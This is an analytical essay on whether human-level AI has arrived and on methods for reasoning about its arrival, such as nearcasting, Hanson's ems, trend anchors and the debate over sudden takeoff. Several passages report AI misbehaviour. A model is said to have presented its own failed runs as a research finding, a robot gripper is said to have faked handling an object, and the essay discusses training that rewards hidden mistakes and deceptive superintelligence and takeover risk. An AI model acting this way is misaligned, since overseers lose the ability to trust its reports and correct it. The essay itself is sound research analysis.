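Some academics thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes and said the evidence was clear. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to computer science.

Their argument, as Erika Johnson describes it in an article for the university, starts from how people judge one another. Nobody has a definitive test for whether a colleague is intelligent. People rely on evidence that accumulates, and Chen and colleagues sort it into three tiers:

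- The first is what a Turing test would require, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the best language models had already reached the first two. Very few humans reach the third, so making it a requirement would imply that most people lack general intelligence.

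Chen and colleagues answer several objections by asking whether the critic would hold a human to the same standard. Language models sometimes invent facts, but people have false memories. No model can do everything, but neither can any person. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. The Hawking example is less convincing than the others because he had learned about the world with a healthy body before he became ill. His case shows that someone can use intelligence without much movement, but not that a mind could acquire it that way.

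The mathematical results of that autumn strengthened the case, since they come close to the third tier. Axios reported that Astra had helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society noted that a more capable model inside OpenAI had produced the proof, and that Astra had put it into verifiable form and then checked it. The proof therefore isn't evidence that Astra could have found it alone.

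The public may have been arguing about the wrong model. If human-level AI first appears inside a company, outsiders may spend months debating whether a weaker, publicly available system qualifies.

Replies to the *Nature* comment mostly disputed its concepts. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser accused Chen and colleagues of begging the question by not first establishing what genuine intelligence is and how anyone could know that a machine has it. That may be a good objection to a theory of mind, but it matters less for the thought experiment, because an analyst can lose a job to a machine whether or not the machine really understands the analysis.

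*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about "AGI", which carries different expectations. Chen and colleagues state that speed, efficiency and profitability are possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition. But speed and low cost are what would put people out of work. If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence had arrived by February 2026 and was not enough to bring about what Turing and Good expected.

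### The case that it had not

The best evidence against arrival comes from attempts to give AI real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' jobs. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his work, and AI failed every task. By October, the group had a set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the output to the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI.

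The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, when Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher might well set the limits too low, but reporting the failures as a finding is worse, because it would mislead anyone who trusted the report.

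Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two of the Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

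The result "none on any task" is weaker evidence against human-level AI than it sounds. Before the October round, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. Epoch also compares AI with specialists it hired for this work, and most adults would fail the same tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI can replace skilled professionals, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is as capable as an ordinary person.

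The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 the best agent had reached 16.1%, up from 2.5% about eight months earlier. It still fell short of the professional on about five projects out of six. These results don't include Astra, which came out later.

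Epoch's results and the Remote Labor Index show that HLMI had not arrived, since it requires machines to beat human workers at every task. They don't show whether AI had met weaker definitions. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, asked only that an AI match most human experts at the majority of the intellectual work people do on computers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI by that standard. He added that its remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. They are presumably also harder to test for, so disputes over whether AI has reached human level may become harder to resolve as AI gets closer to it.

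### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to agree on when AGI arrived, because their original terms gave Microsoft rights only to OpenAI's technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. These terms gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates.

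The change made it much less risky for Brockman, OpenAI's president, to say "we're there" in September. A few months earlier, the remark might have set off a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Stratechery's interviewer alluded to this when he called the definition of AGI a "fraught thing" for OpenAI and said he thought it was finally out of the agreement.

The companies may have had other commercial reasons for changing the terms. Still, they had access to the models and a strong financial incentive to write a workable definition, and they ended up using calendar dates instead. Governments and the public know less about the models, so they seem unlikely to find it easier to agree on the day human-level AI arrived.

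### A threshold without an agreed day

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who earlier worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that "AGI" can be a meaningful term even if it grows vague as AI gets closer to it. He compares it to a road trip from Texas to Chicago. The driver knows where they are going, but near the end they pass through miles of suburbs. They couldn't say at which traffic light they arrived, though by evening they are in Chicago.

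The Chicago comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a blurred boundary makes a term meaningless. It works less well if people who use the same word are heading for different places. The 69-year gap between the survey forecasts for HLMI and for full automation seems too large to be the blurred edge of a single destination. "The West" may be a better comparison, because travelers can agree that they are going there but disagree by a thousand miles about where it begins, and so about whether they have arrived.

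In introducing an interview with Irving, Reed reports Irving's view that governments should already have slowed the race toward superintelligence, and that the useful advice is to do it now. That advice doesn't depend on identifying exactly when AI reaches human level.

The lack of an agreed date is a bigger problem for the thought experiment, because many of its conclusions concern what happens within a set time after AGI arrives. Suppose someone predicts that unemployment will double within a year of AGI. If AGI had arrived by the time of the *Nature* comment, the doubling should happen by February 2027. If it arrived when Huang said so, the deadline is September 2027, and if AGI means HLMI, the year hasn't started. Depending on the arrival date, the same unemployment figures could refute the prediction, confirm it or have no bearing on it.

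Plans that depend on an announcement have the same weakness. A company that intends to tighten its security "once we have AGI" may find that its staff never agree that AGI has arrived. It could instead commit to act when AI matches professionals on half of the Remote Labor Index, or when an AI can do a security engineer's job for less than the engineer's salary. People could still argue about whether those conditions were right, but they would be much more likely to notice when AI had met them.

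## How can one reason about an arrival that has not happened?

Nobody can run an experiment to see what happens when human-level AI arrives. Physicists have often faced the same difficulty and used thought experiments instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, the central question about these is how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking. People who reason about human-level AI mostly combine an invented case with what they already know about economics, computing or governments. They specify the AI and hold the background fixed, then draw inferences using only knowledge that people would accept without the scenario. Finally, they relax the assumptions one at a time and check which consequences still follow.

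The last step matters because a conclusion may depend on an assumption other than the arrival of the AI. If unemployment rises sharply in a scenario where governments do nothing, the cause could be the AI or the inaction. The author can tell which only by changing one and keeping the other the same.

### Nearcasting and Magma

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like the present one. He proposed it because he thought AI could make this the most important century ever but found it hard to say what anyone should do about it. Many actions that would help on one theory of how things will go would do harm on another. For example, helping a careful company move faster is good if the main danger is a careless rival but bad if the main danger is haste.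 With AI an unknown number of decades away, he couldn't tell which theory to act on.

He took the name from nowcasting. FiveThirtyEight, an American website that analyzed polls, ran a "Now-Cast" that estimated who would win an election if it took place that day. This is easier than forecasting the result on election day, because nothing can happen between now and the vote. Similarly, a nearcaster doesn't have to guess what governments and AI methods will be like in 2050. But unlike a nowcaster, a nearcaster has no polls to work from and no eventual election to check the method against. The analogy therefore shows why the question is easier, but it gives no reason to trust the answer.

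Karnofsky built his main case around an invented AI company called Magma, borrowing many of the details from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they could build transformative AI soon, say within a year, but they haven't built it yet.
- Magma trains its AI by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people approving or disapproving of the results. Nobody can tell much about what is going on inside the AI.
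- Magma can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime.
- The rest of the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses, but economic growth hasn't passed 30% a year, which would be roughly ten times the current rate.

If people train an AI by rewarding results that look good to them, they will sometimes reward it for hiding a mistake they would have penalized. If Magma can delay for months, it should spend that time testing for this problem. If a rival is only weeks behind, the advice to spend months testing no longer works, but the worry about hidden mistakes remains because it comes from the training method.

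The advice can change even within Karnofsky's range. Magma has time for a nine-month safety test if it has 24 months to spare, but not if it has six. In the follow-up, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky declined to rank the main activities of Magma and an imaginary international agency because the ranking was "too sensitive to details of the situation".

Some assumptions affect a scenario's conclusions more than the reasoning built on them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described five plans that differ mainly in how much effort companies and governments are willing to make. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most support, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These numbers are his judgments, but if they are even roughly right, a scenario that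 doesn't specify how hard people are trying omits most of what determines the risk.

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, and called all of them speculative. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ. It directs attention to early arrivals, which he thought deserved extra planning because people would have the least time to react. And people can repeat it every few years and learn from how their conclusions change. He didn't consider this a "good" feedback loop, but thought better ones were scarce. Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) gives some idea of what a repeat looks like. It also follows a company called Magma, but assumes that AI will soon automate AI development and that software improvements alone might quickly make it superhuman. Comparing the two shows how people's assumptions changed in about three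 years, but not which assumptions were right.

He also accepted that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight. He therefore looked for conclusions that don't depend on details, as climate scientists can predict warmer decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. For the same reason, he trusted claims about extreme technologies more than claims about moderate ones. Whether people will adopt a slightly better product depends on regulators, habits and price, but if a technology is powerful enough, even its smallest plausible effect is enormous.

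The weakest part of the Magma case, which Karnofsky pointed out himself, is the assumption that transformative AI is a year away and the world has hardly changed. This requires the world to go from familiar to unrecognizable very quickly. He expected a faster transition than most people imagine, but not quite that fast. He kept the assumption because one momentous decision about a powerful system is easier to think about than a long series of small ones. He planned to work out the simple case, then generalize to a company deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous.

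That generalization may be harder than it sounds. A company making its twentieth such decision has records of what went wrong after the first nineteen, but it may also have become used to giving approval.

### What arrives before AGI

To test this weak step, one can keep the AI the same and change only the world it arrives in. Two of the three routes to AGI that Forethought compares differ in roughly this way. On the "silent" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents drive growth across many industries first. (On the third path, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions.)

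| | Silent path | Turbocharged economy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with AI agents | Very little | People have learned to handle them by trial and error |
| Work and wealth | Much as now | Many people have lost their jobs, and there are more billionaires and some trillionaires |
| Who is in charge | Much the same institutions | Possibly quite different groups |
| Useful preparation | Automate safety research, and perhaps arrange a coordinated slowdown | Write legal and technical rules for AI agents, and keep power from concentrating |

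Magma is on the silent path, or very near it. If it were on the turbocharged path, people would still sometimes reward an AI for hiding its mistakes, unless years of using agents had led companies to change how they train AI. But the advice to leave most other problems for superintelligent AI to solve would fail, because many of those problems would arise before it existed. It is also hard to say whether governments would be better prepared. Forethought considers it possible that they would be richer, more experienced and more willing to pay for safety, but also that they would be dealing with mass unemployment and decisions made in secret by small elites.

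Forethought doubts that the silent path is the most likely one. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so systems somewhat below AGI should already be capable enough to change a great deal. Slow adoption could still keep the world looking familiar, but Forethought argues that people can adopt a technology very quickly once it is good enough. It doesn't think planning for the silent path is clearly wrong, since few others would be working on the problem if AGI did arrive that way. But it suspects that the path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture.

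Karnofsky gave much the same fact as a reason for choosing his scenario. Both can be right, because a simple case is a sensible place to start, but people who work one out in detail may never go on to consider the complicated one.

Forethought suggests that people might be able to change the order of developments, for instance by speeding up AI tools that help groups share information and reach agreements, so that they arrive before superintelligent AI. If so, part of the background depends on what the planners do.

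### One technology and standard theory

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used a bolder version of the method in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposed a single technology, a computer model of a particular human brain, copied from a scan closely enough to think and work as that person did. He calls these models "ems". He assumed they are cheap to make, then applied standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other fields to work out what their world would be like. Where he needed another assumption, he chose the most likely or the simplest. For example, he usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation.

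Unlike Karnofsky, who kept the world as familiar as possible, Hanson described as much change as theory could support. In his scenario, most ems live in a few hot, crowded cities and work mostly in virtual reality, often as copies that last only for one short task. He estimated that their economy would double every few weeks, based on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates.

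Hanson was describing this future, not recommending it. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says he looks first for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", since people can't usefully decide where to push the future without knowing where it would go otherwise. He also didn't need to be sure that ems would come first. He told Scientific American that if nobody knows which disruptive technologies will appear, researchers can define many scenarios, apply theory to each, and use betting markets to estimate which are likely.

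Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, accepted the technology for the sake of argument in Econlib (2016) but still found that Hanson's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". His most damaging criticism, in another Econlib post, is that everything depends on which people get copied, and there is no standard theory for predicting that. Hanson expected competition to favor the most productive, so that typical ems would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. Caplan thought people would copy the most "robot-like" humans and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson does discuss slavery, arguing that when wages barely cover the cost of running an em, owning one brings in little more than hiring one. That is a good reply about profits, but it doesn't settle which personalities buyers would choose. The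 dispute also shows that many details can be wrong at once when they depend on the same premise.

Caplan also complained on Econlib that only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans. He said an author with an open mind about whether ems are as human as anyone else would have given biological humans about half. This is a fair complaint about the choice of subject, but it doesn't affect whether the predictions about ems are right.

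Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived has also held up poorly. Language models have come much closer than that without anyone copying a human brain. This doesn't undermine the whole book. His conclusions about how long ems stay employable rest on human brains becoming set in their ways, and there is no obvious reason to apply them to a language model. But his conclusions about pay rest mainly on how cheaply a trained worker can be copied, and software that isn't based on a brain can be copied cheaply too.

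### A check on trend lines

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made more modest use of thought experiments. He preferred to forecast AI by extending current trends, but worried that larger models keep gaining abilities that nobody designed and that earlier trends didn't predict. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he proposed using several "anchors", or things that future AI might resemble. Two of these are today's systems and humans, though comparing AI to people has a mixed record. For the third, he suggested imagining a machine that perfectly achieves whatever its developers trained it to achieve, and asking what it would do.

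The third anchor can lead to predictions that the others miss. If developers train a machine to produce likely text, a perfect version will do so whether or not the text is true. The machine will repeat myths that people often repeat, and getting better at its task won't stop it from doing so. Steinhardt pointed out that researchers had already found language models imitating human falsehoods this way.

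He also asked what would happen if an AI did most of its learning on the job rather than in training. Its behavior might then depend less on what its developers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could be sudden, because learning on the job is much faster than training. AI has since moved some way in this direction. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them.

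In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current AI systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2, with much smaller weights for everything else. Suppose that these three anchors put the chance of some development at 10%, 30% and 60%. Their weighted average is:

(4 × 10% + 3 × 30% + 2 × 60%) ÷ 9 ≈ 28%

Steinhardt thought it equally defensible to weight thought experiments twice as heavily as current systems. Swapping the 4 and the 2 gives about 39%. Using only trends gives 10%, so in this example ignoring the thought experiment changes the estimate more than swapping the weights does. He considered ratios of 5 to 1 or more indefensible in either direction. A commenter objected that weights mean little without a specific question, since future AI will be like humans in some ways and unlike them in others. Steinhardt had already said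 that the right weights depend on the question, so the numbers are best read as a warning against relying on one kind of evidence.

Steinhardt's case for thought experiments depends partly on how often AI surprises people who extend trends. He called these surprises "emergent", a term from the study of complex systems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the term for new higher-level properties that a simpler theory can describe without tracking every part, as temperature describes a gas without following each molecule. By that standard, a larger model's new skill isn't emergent merely because nobody expected it. Steinhardt's argument doesn't require the surprises to be emergent in this sense. The steady improvement that Mertens and colleagues found across thousands of work tasks suggests that trends predict average performance better than he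 feared. Trends may still be a poor guide to what an AI will do with its abilities, which is what his best examples are about.

Steinhardt considered thought experiments good at pointing to large problems but bad at getting the details right. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than anything else in the world, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Safeguards designed for a single dominant AI might not work for many systems of varying ability.

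### A falling wage, step by step

Hanson's conclusion about pay is a good one to examine closely, because it should apply to any AI that people can copy cheaply. He argued that once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs, with a thousand useful adjustments to their minds available, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. A simplified version for ordinary AI, with invented numbers, starts from a job that now pays $40 an hour:

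1. An AI can do every task in the job as well as the people who do it.
2. Running the AI costs $5 for each hour of human work it replaces.
3. Employers can rent as many copies as they want at that price.
4. The law lets employers choose freely, and they compete for customers.
5. So employers will soon refuse to pay people much more than $5 an hour for the job.

One can almost as easily tell a story in which pay rises. Suppose that writing a report takes ten hours and costs $400. If AI does nine hours' worth of the work for $45 and a person does the last hour for $40, the price falls to $85. If customers then order more than ten times as many reports, employers need more human hours than before, and pay may rise.

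John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *On Thought Experiments* (2004) that pairs like this show that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Anything we learn about the world from them comes from their premises, including unstated ones. When two thought experiments contradict each other, at least one must contain a mistake, and writing out the premises is the way to find it.

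Norton's example comes from special relativity, in which a moving object is shorter along its direction of travel. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, then sends it gliding at an angle toward the slot it left. Seen from the plate, the rod has shrunk, so it passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the slot has shrunk, but the rod still gets through because the two are tilted relative to each other. Norton shows that the rod seems unable to pass because of an unstated assumption that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. The apparent contradiction is therefore no reason to conclude that nothing really shrinks.

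The wage stories differ in their first premise. In the first, the AI can do every task in the job, and in the second, it can do all but one. Each conclusion may follow from its premises, so arguing about whether AI "lowers wages" is pointless until people agree on what the AI can't do.

Norton's approach also helps identify premises that are easy to overlook. If, for example, there are only enough chips for AI to do a tenth of the work, employers will bid up the rent for a copy until it costs nearly as much as a person. Pay then stays near $40, and whoever owns the chips collects most of the $35 difference. Hanson's conclusion still holds in a sense, because pay matches the cost of renting hardware, but the hardware has become expensive and pay has not collapsed. The shortage would end quickly in his scenario, where factories can produce new workers as fast as other equipment, but it could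 last much longer with today's chip factories.

The effect attributed to AGI also depends on the assumed background. On Forethought's turbocharged path, less capable AI might have pushed pay down to $15 before AGI arrived. The final wage would still be $5, but AGI would account for $10 of the fall instead of $35.

Kathleen Wilkes, a philosopher who wrote about personal identity, made a different objection in 1988. Her colleagues often imagined people splitting in two and asked which one was the original. *Reconsidering a transplant* (Beck, 2016) quotes her questions about how often people in such a world split, whether they can prevent it, and what happens to marriage, or to universities that might double in size within days. According to *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017), she held that a thought experiment should change one thing and keep the rest of the world as it is, as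 in a laboratory experiment. If the background is vague, readers fill it in differently, and nobody can tell whether their answers come from the splitting or from what they filled in.

Wilkes thought that far-fetched cases face a dilemma. Biology rules out the splitting in the world as it is, and in a world different enough to allow it, people no longer know what they would want to say about anything. Karnofsky's Magma scenario faces a milder version. If he keeps today's world, transformative AI has to appear almost without warning, but if he lets AI change the world first, he loses the familiar background that made the question manageable. This dilemma is milder because a very fast takeoff is unlikely but possible, and because Forethought can describe a changed economy in outline.

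Her objection applies more strongly to the wage argument. Two readers can accept that pay falls to $5 and still imagine opposite outcomes for the worker. One assumes that prices stay the same, so the worker is destitute. The other assumes that AI has cut prices by 90%, so $5 buys what $50 used to and the worker is better off. A third might expect people to live on benefits or on income from shares. In Hanson's own scenario, humans live comfortably at the edges of a world where ems do most jobs.

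Norton's view suggests, though, that an author only has to specify the details the argument depends on. Newton's argument about a spinning bucket of water doesn't depend on whether the bucket is wood or leather, so he didn't need to specify the material. The wage argument does depend on the supply of chips, so its author has to specify that. An author who also draws conclusions about poverty has to specify prices, benefits and who owns the machines, but can leave out marriage.

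Beck answers Wilkes more directly by arguing that thought experiments can refute a theory but can hardly confirm one. A single case is enough for a refutation, and it needs little detail as long as the missing detail doesn't hide something impossible. The wage argument meets that standard as a refutation of the claim that skilled workers will always be able to earn what they earn now. A finance ministry would want more, because an official who accepts that pay could collapse still has to decide how much to set aside for benefits, and by what year.

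## Could human-level AI arrive suddenly?

A finance ministry would also want to know how much notice it would get. "Sudden" can mean at least three things here, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the others:

- **A jump in capability.** The best AI in existence becomes far more capable than the previous best within days or months.
- **A jump in public knowledge.** Outsiders learn all at once about a system that its developers have had for some time, or whose importance nobody had noticed.
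- **A jump in effects.** Jobs, economic growth or military power change quickly once AI passes some point.

Any of these can happen alone. A company that steadily and secretly improved its AI for two years could surprise the public without any jump in capability. A breakthrough too expensive for most employers would be a jump in capability with little effect on jobs.

Steady improvement can also have sudden effects. Suppose a firm uses AI to write reports and pays people to check every one. Raising the share of correct reports from 90% to 99% saves little while people still have to read them all. Once the AI is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking, most of those jobs disappear at once. Slow adoption would make the losses more gradual across the economy, since firms wouldn't all stop checking in the same month.

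### The brain in a box

The best-known story about a jump in capability is the "brain in a box". Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he describes AI progressing for some time without changing the world much, with advances such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as good as a person at most mental tasks.

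Garfinkel distinguished the sudden arrival of human-level AI from a later leap from human level to superintelligence. Writers on AI risk had argued at length for the later leap, but he found that they often took the sudden arrival of human-level AI for granted.

He thought gradual progress, which he called "smooth expansion", was more likely. AI would learn to do more kinds of tasks each year, while individual systems would become more general and work for longer without supervision. By the time one system could do everything a person can, many other very capable systems would already exist. His colleague Eric Drexler doubted that general systems would ever matter so much, because specialized ones are often easier to build and perform better.

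Gradual progress weakens arguments about risk that assume people will meet a very powerful AI with no experience of weaker ones. Garfinkel gave the example of a robot gripper, trained in simulation, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was handling the object. A fault like that does little harm in a weak system, and developers can test remedies and adjust them as systems improve. They could also use moderately advanced AI to check the next generation. Governments could see roughly what was coming, although Garfinkel admitted that people have seen climate change coming and still not dealt with it adequately.

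Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, objected that a superintelligent AI would know better than to give any warning. Garfinkel replied that less competent systems would probably have attempted cruder deceptions long before, and people would have noticed. Lempel also asked whether an AI that was good at science would quickly program its own successor. Garfinkel answered that science involves many tasks. Producing a new computer chip, for instance, takes a long list of skills, so AI would probably take over a growing share of the work, with no single year in which research became automatic.

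Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, a number he called "somewhat made up". When Lempel asked how large he meant, he suggested economic growth rising from about 3% to 50% or more in a single year. This measures economic effects, so a superhuman system that stayed inside a laboratory wouldn't count.

He said that an argument from evolution would be most likely to change his mind. Relatively few generations, and probably few mutations, separate people who can go to the moon from ancestors who could make only the crudest tools. If AI development retraced that history over a century, almost everything interesting might happen in the last year or even the last month. He wanted somebody to show that the two processes are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

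So far, language models have developed more like a smooth expansion than a brain in a box. By late 2026 they could help prove famous theorems but still couldn't do Epoch AI's research tasks as well as its employees could. Their developers had also spent years watching weaker versions fail.

### Byrnes's case for a jump

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks this record is about the wrong technology. In 2025 he defended a scenario close to the "brain in a box", in which a new kind of AI goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years.

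Byrnes regards the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a fairly uniform learning algorithm and the main source of human intelligence. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered and that language models lack. He expected that language models would never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

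He thought that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research would make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has millions of person-years of research in that interval. He reasoned that language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them little help in going beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go by playing against itself. Hardly anyone would pay attention until it could do something that language models couldn't, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could quickly make it larger and faster and run many copies.

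He also expected it to need very little computing power. He guessed that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. In practice, he expected researchers to use about ten H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He thought a single run might take the system from irrelevant to superintelligent.

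Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this doesn't require machines to design better machines. In terms of Bostrom's formula, takeoff is fast in *AI 2027* because the effort going into AI grows even faster than the difficulty of improving it. In Byrnes's scenario, takeoff is fast because the new kind of AI is easy to improve, so progress would be fast even if the effort stayed the same.

If he is right, superintelligence would probably arrive in a world much like today's, possibly before anyone had used the new kind of AI outside a laboratory. Tens of thousands of people or groups would have enough computing power to train it, so monitoring giant data centers would help only slightly. He thought the breakthrough was probably 5 to 25 years away.

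Byrnes argued that such a powerful method could exist even though nobody had found it yet. He conceded that hugely profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years, but pointed out that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time either. Mathematicians had also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. A proof might be elegant in hindsight, he wrote, and still take enormous work to discover.

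That example is now less convincing. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming software, rather than become anything like autonomous researchers. He seems to have underestimated them. But his main claim is that a much more efficient method exists, and that could be true however good language models become. They might even find it. Byrnes anticipated this and said he wasn't sure it would matter, because he was concerned with what would happen after the discovery.

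### Would a half-finished version be useful?

In a detailed reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers would have a worse version of the new method before they had a good one. They could combine this early version with language models and run it on huge numbers of chips to make up for its inefficiency. He expected that somebody with a much bigger computer would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

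He also doubted that a simple idea has to be quick to develop. He wrote that much of what makes language models work would fit into a 30-page guide, but that it took researchers many years to work out. Byrnes had challenged his critics to say what would hold progress back between human level and superintelligence. Greenblatt answered that early versions of human-level AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match a top expert, and that reducing this would take time.

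Byrnes agreed that the new AI would work badly before it worked well, but thought that at that stage it would do nothing language models couldn't already do. He also doubted that mixing in imitation would help. When people hear a remark they don't understand, they ask what it means. He thought a part of the brain that made them repeat the remark in similar situations would get in the way of learning.

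Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison weakens Byrnes's case. The older programs were already quite good, and AlphaGo needed vast computing power and a year or two to beat the best humans. By analogy, language models would automate a lot of human work before the new method passed them, and by then the world would no longer look much like today's.

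Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should be useful too. Someone else replied that engineers may not find them in that order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

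The example of the steam engine seems a good answer to the claim that partial versions of a technology must be useful, but it doesn't show that partial versions of human-level AI would be useless. Byrnes's argument works only if they would be nearly useless, since otherwise companies would build, sell and improve them in public.

Greenblatt put the chance of a narrow version of the scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group has built powerful AI. He also assumed that other groups weren't deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of government rules. He said he might change the number after more thought, and that in a forecast he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more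 likely.

Greenblatt's estimate covers only a transition within two weeks, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that Byrnes is right. If the transition took 18 months, Byrnes would still be right about nearly everything that matters. Greenblatt gave higher probabilities for a broader event, a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress. He put the chance at about 10% before AI could fully automate AI research, and about 20% before AI became vastly superhuman.

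He also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the brain in a box, because the gradual view predicted it and the sudden view didn't. He gave this evidence a weight of only about two to one, which would lower a 50% belief in the sudden view to 33%, and a 90% belief to only 82%. Byrnes's scenario is both frightening and hard to test because it predicts almost no visible signs until very late.

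### How often technologies jump

One way to judge such a scenario without settling how brains work is to ask how often other technologies have improved suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others to find inventions that might have caused a jump, then chose measures of progress for which they could find historical data.

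They expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800:

actual progress = 800 − 600 = 200 units

200 units ÷ 2 units a year = 100 years' worth of progress

size of the jump = 100 − 5 = 95 years

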